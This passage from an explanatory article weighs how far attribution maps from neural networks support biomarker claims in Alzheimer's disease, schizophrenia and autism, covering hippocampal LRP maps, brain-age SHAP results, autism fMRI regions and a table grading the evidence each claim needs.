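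Part of that correlation could arise without any special role for the hippocampus. LRP divides the network's output among the voxels, so a confident diagnosis can raise scores throughout the brain. Hippocampal volume correlated with the brain's total score at −0.62. If the hippocampus always received the same share of the total, its score would also correlate with volume at −0.62. The stronger correlation of −0.87 suggests that the hippocampus receives a larger share when it is smaller.

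Even this doesn't prove that the network learned to use the hippocampus. LRP scores depend partly on each voxel's input value, and the inputs here were deviations from the expected amount of grey matter. A badly shrunken hippocampus could score highly partly because its input values were extreme. The correlation also varied across the ten networks from cross-validation, from −0.44 to −0.88, so volume accounted for 19% to 77% of the variation in the score.

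The researchers also tested the network more directly by halving the grey matter values within a 30 mm cube in one healthy person's scan and moving the cube across the brain. The predicted probability of disease rose most when the cube covered regions that the LRP maps had marked. This is better evidence about what the network uses, although it comes from a single person.

### Why the maps add little about the disease

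Dyrba and colleagues' network was hardly better at diagnosis than hippocampal volume alone. The table gives areas under the curve in three cohorts that they did not use for training.

| Cohort | Dementia, volume alone | Dementia, network | Mild impairment, volume alone | Mild impairment, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI-3 (a later phase of ADNI) | 0.917 | 0.913 | 0.683 | 0.684 |
| AIBL (Australia) | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.741 | 0.763 |
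| DELCODE (Germany) | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

Dyrba and colleagues acknowledge that these results indicate limited value in replacing volume with a network for this purpose. Researchers did not need an attribution map to find the biomarker in this case, hippocampal volume. Philip Scheltens and colleagues described shrinkage in this part of the brain on MRI in 1992. The maps give someone auditing the network some reassurance that it relies on a sensible feature.

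Dyrba and colleagues see more promise in distinguishing between types of dementia, where doctors lack clear imaging criteria. A map could teach researchers more there, but they would also have less prior knowledge to check it against.

### Choosing the map that looks right

Agreement with prior knowledge is weaker evidence if that knowledge helped to choose the map. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, made an early case for LRP in Alzheimer's disease, partly because its high-scoring areas matched the literature. They focused on a setting that shows only positive contributions, because the disease can affect small areas that other settings might hide. The reason is sensible, and they tested other settings too, but an expectation about the disease still influenced their choice.

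The problem is worse when researchers look at many maps first. Suppose a team tries three methods with four settings each, and every map has a 10% chance of ranking the hippocampus among the top ten regions by luck. If the maps were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be

$$1 - 0.9^{12} = 72\%.$$

Maps of the same network are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 10%. If the team publishes only the map with the bright hippocampus, readers can't tell how much selection contributed to the result.

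Prior knowledge can also be too broad to rule anything out. *A new classification network for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease in class-imbalance MRI datasets* presents Grad-CAM maps that mainly cover the thalamus and the cortex and treats them as evidence that the network can find likely sites of disease. Alzheimer's disease eventually affects much of the brain, so most maps will include some plausible region.

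Agreement between papers can be less independent than it looks. Munroe and colleagues report that studies using LRP and guided backpropagation consistently marked the hippocampi and other parts of the temporal lobe. But two papers, one by Böhle and colleagues and one by Eitel and Ritter, used the same 969 ADNI scans.

Evidence is more convincing if it wasn't used to choose the map. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis describe how Qiu and colleagues trained a network to give a probability of Alzheimer's disease for each part of the brain. In tissue examined after death, regions with high probabilities also had more amyloid and tau, the proteins that accumulate in the disease. The network produced these probabilities directly, without a separate explanation method.

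### Grey matter in schizophrenia

Psychiatry has no equivalent of the hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease, a region with well-established damage that a map can be checked against. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in schizophrenia* (Srivastava and Srivastava, 2026), a review of 330 studies, reports that schizophrenia still lacks objective diagnostic biomarkers. Doctors diagnose it from symptoms and history. The most extreme grey matter losses are seldom in the same place from one patient to the next, so a map has no agreed pattern to match.

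The review cites a meta-analysis of 119 MRI studies in which classifiers detected 79.1% of patients with schizophrenia and cleared 80.0% of controls. Among 10,000 people, of whom 100 have schizophrenia, such a classifier would flag 79 patients and 1,980 people without the illness, so about 4% of those flagged would have it. The proportion would be higher in a psychiatric clinic, but doctors there have to distinguish schizophrenia from other illnesses, and most of these studies compared patients with healthy people.

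A claim about brain age shows how a finding can change between datasets. In *Gray matter volume drives the brain age gap in schizophrenia*, Ballester, Suh and colleagues (2023) investigated why models tend to overestimate the age of people with the illness. They applied one pre-trained model, built from decision trees instead of a neural network, to four datasets. They used SHAP to score the model's 1,084 brain measurements, then compared patients with controls on the 11 highest-scoring ones.

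| Dataset | Extra years in patients, compared with controls (95% interval) | Measurements with different SHAP scores in patients |
|---|---|---|
| COBRE | 4.8 (2.4 to 7.2) | Right putamen |
| MCIC | 6.9 (4.7 to 9.0) | Total grey matter, brain stem, right thalamus, three parts of the superior temporal sulcus |
| UCLA | 2.1 (−0.4 to 4.5) | None |
| TOPSY | 2.5 (−1.0 to 6.2) | None |

No measurement appears in more than one dataset, even though the model was the same throughout. The UCLA data included only 50 patients, so some real differences may have gone undetected. TOPSY consisted mostly of young people early in the illness, and the model's predictions for its controls were wrong by 16 years on average.

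The main claim, based on pooling the four datasets, is that the score for total grey matter volume was more strongly related to the age overestimate in patients than in controls. The relationship went in the same direction in each dataset but was significant only in COBRE and MCIC.

Those are also the two datasets that may have shared participants with the model's training data. Because the model was trained on healthy people, it might fit some of the controls unusually well and exaggerate their difference from patients. Ballester and colleagues think this is unlikely to have affected the findings, because the model's error was below one year for only a few participants.

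A modest claim survives. Many earlier studies found that people with schizophrenia have less grey matter on average, and this probably contributes to the model's overestimate. The result doesn't identify a particular region.

It isn't clear that the pattern is specific to schizophrenia either. The estimate for the same relationship was 1.71 in schizophrenia and 0.24 in depression, where it was not significant. But the interval for depression ran from −1.86 to 2.36, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one in schizophrenia.

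### The visual cortex in autism

Autism studies differ more clearly about which brain regions matter. Vidya, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data*, used ABIDE I, a collection of functional scans from many research centres. Integrated Gradients highlighted the primary and secondary visual cortex across several ways of preparing the data. LIME did little better than random in their test of how well the methods identified useful regions.

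Agreement across preparation methods makes it less likely that one processing step created the result. However, every version came from the same people in the same scanning sessions, so agreement doesn't rule out differences in how the groups behaved during the scans. For example, activity in the visual cortex depends on whether a person's eyes are open. If one group closed their eyes more often, changing the preparation wouldn't remove the resulting difference in activity.

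Studies using other networks and explanation methods have highlighted different regions. *Automated Detection of Autism Spectrum Disorder Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) used plain gradients on the same collection. Judging by its coordinates, one of the four leading regions appears to lie in the right parietal lobe, well away from the primary visual cortex. *Hierarchical neighbor integration graph attention network for autism spectrum disorder diagnosis* (2026) reports high gradient scores in the medial prefrontal, orbitofrontal and temporal cortex, and in some posterior areas. These studies differ in both network and explanation method, so their disagreement doesn't show which result is wrong.

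Two studies partly agree on a different area, the posterior cingulate cortex. It was among the 2026 network's leading regions and is part of the default mode network, which is active when people rest or think about themselves. *Identifying Autism from Neural Representations of Social Interactions* (2014) found that autistic participants lacked a component of activity in the posterior cingulate and precuneus when they thought about social interactions. That study used a different task and no deep learning, so the two results are unlikely to share an error from the explanation method. But the default mode network is large, so a partial match with it is easy to find.

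Recurrence across hospitals can also be misleading. *A novel approach for ASD recognition based on graph attention networks* lists 19 to 24 of the atlas's about 200 regions as important for each of five sites. Regions 40, 42, 44 and 47 appear on all five lists, whereas random lists of these lengths would almost never share even one region. The study suggests that such recurring regions may matter in autism at any site.

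The same regions may also recur because of how the software orders or selects them. Four of the five lists contain every region from 40 to 47, and one contains every region from 32 to 47, even though these numbers are only labels. Shuffling the labels and retraining the network would test this explanation. If the same numbers came up again, now attached to different parts of the brain, the recurrence would be an artefact.

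Other autism studies come closer to a biomarker claim because they link scores to symptoms or repeat the analysis in a new cohort. *Identification of robust and interpretable brain signatures of autism* (Supekar, Ryali and colleagues, 2021) used data from 1,004 people in ABIDE and a Stanford cohort to distinguish autistic children from other children and predict symptom severity. *Deep learning identifies robust gender differences in functional brain organization* applied Integrated Gradients to networks that distinguish autistic females from autistic males, and found similar regions in a separate cohort. Features of the primary motor cortex also predicted the severity of repetitive behaviour in females. These results support a claim about sex differences within autism, but they can't show which regions distinguish autistic people from others.

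*Structural connectome alterations between individuals with autism and neurotypical controls* reports correlations of 0.65 to 0.73 between symptoms and Integrated Gradients scores, higher than those between symptoms and the structural connections themselves. It used canonical correlation analysis, which searches for the combinations of scores and symptoms that correlate most strongly. This search can find high correlations by chance, so the same combinations need to be tested in new people.

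### Should researchers re-evaluate earlier findings?

Siegel and colleagues argue that their benchmark casts doubt on potentially many studies that used Grad-CAM or standard LRP. They suggest re-evaluating these studies' findings with validated methods, particularly strong claims about exact location.

In the Alzheimer's maps from Dyrba and colleagues, the thalamus finding is a better candidate for re-evaluation than the hippocampus finding. The study's LRP rules closely resemble a version that, in the benchmark, gave distant tissue higher scores than the hippocampus in 72% of people, although some of those scores may reflect useful context. The hippocampus finding doesn't depend on the maps, because volume measurements also support it. The thalamus also appeared on the maps, but the cube test can't show whether the network used it, because a 30 mm cube can cover parts of both the thalamus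 and the hippocampus.

Rahman, Calhoun and Plis also criticize current practice, but they consider attribution maps useful for exploring data and finding faults in models. An earlier finding can therefore still serve as a hypothesis, especially if it has appeared more than once. However, they doubt that researchers should simply look for features that several methods share, because the methods measure different aspects of a model. They would benchmark each method separately before combining results.

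How much a repeated finding adds depends on whether the two maps could share a mistake. Suppose a disease affects 10% of regions, and a map marks 60% of the affected regions and 20% of the others. The chance that a marked region is affected is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 25\%.$$

If a second map marks the same region and its errors are independent of the first map's, the chance that the region is correctly marked rises from 25% to 50%. If the second map repeats 80% of the first map's marks, whether right or wrong, the chance stays at 25%. Two LRP maps of the same ADNI participants are closer to this case, while a map and a tissue study are closer to having independent errors.

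This is a reason to re-evaluate strong claims about location, but not to discard the regions. If a method fails a benchmark, its maps are weaker evidence that the disease affects a region, but the failure isn't evidence that the disease spares it. Re-evaluation can also be easy when researchers share their networks. Dyrba and colleagues published their trained networks and code, so another team could apply SmoothGrad without collecting new scans.

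### Grading the claims

The evidence a claim needs depends on how much it says about the disease or the patient.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Where the examples stand |
|---|---|---|
| This network uses the region | A tested explanation method, and a change in output when the region changes | Good support for the hippocampus, though the direct test used one person |
| Networks trained on this disease usually use it | Retrained networks and a second cohort | Good support for the hippocampus, weak for the visual cortex in autism |
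| The disease affects the region | A direct comparison of patients and controls that takes account of scanner, age and motion | Strong for the hippocampus, and for total grey matter in schizophrenia as an average difference |
| A measurement of the region is a diagnostic biomarker | A fixed definition, repeat scans, and accuracy in new people, including people with similar illnesses | Strongest for hippocampal volume, not established for the psychiatric examples |
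| A patient's own map is a biomarker | All of the above for the map itself, plus better predictions than simpler measurements give | Early evidence in dementia |

The early evidence in the last row comes from Leonardsen and colleagues, who used LRP maps to improve dementia forecasts. A stricter test would compare the maps with simple measurements such as hippocampal volume.

To turn the visual cortex finding into a biomarker claim, researchers would have to define a measurement, such as the average connectivity between the primary visual cortex and a named set of regions. They would measure it twice in the same people and record whether their eyes were open. They would then test it at new hospitals on people referred for an autism assessment, many of whom turn out to have a different condition. If the measurement distinguished the autistic people from the others in that group, it could become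 a diagnostic biomarker even if later attribution maps highlighted other regions.
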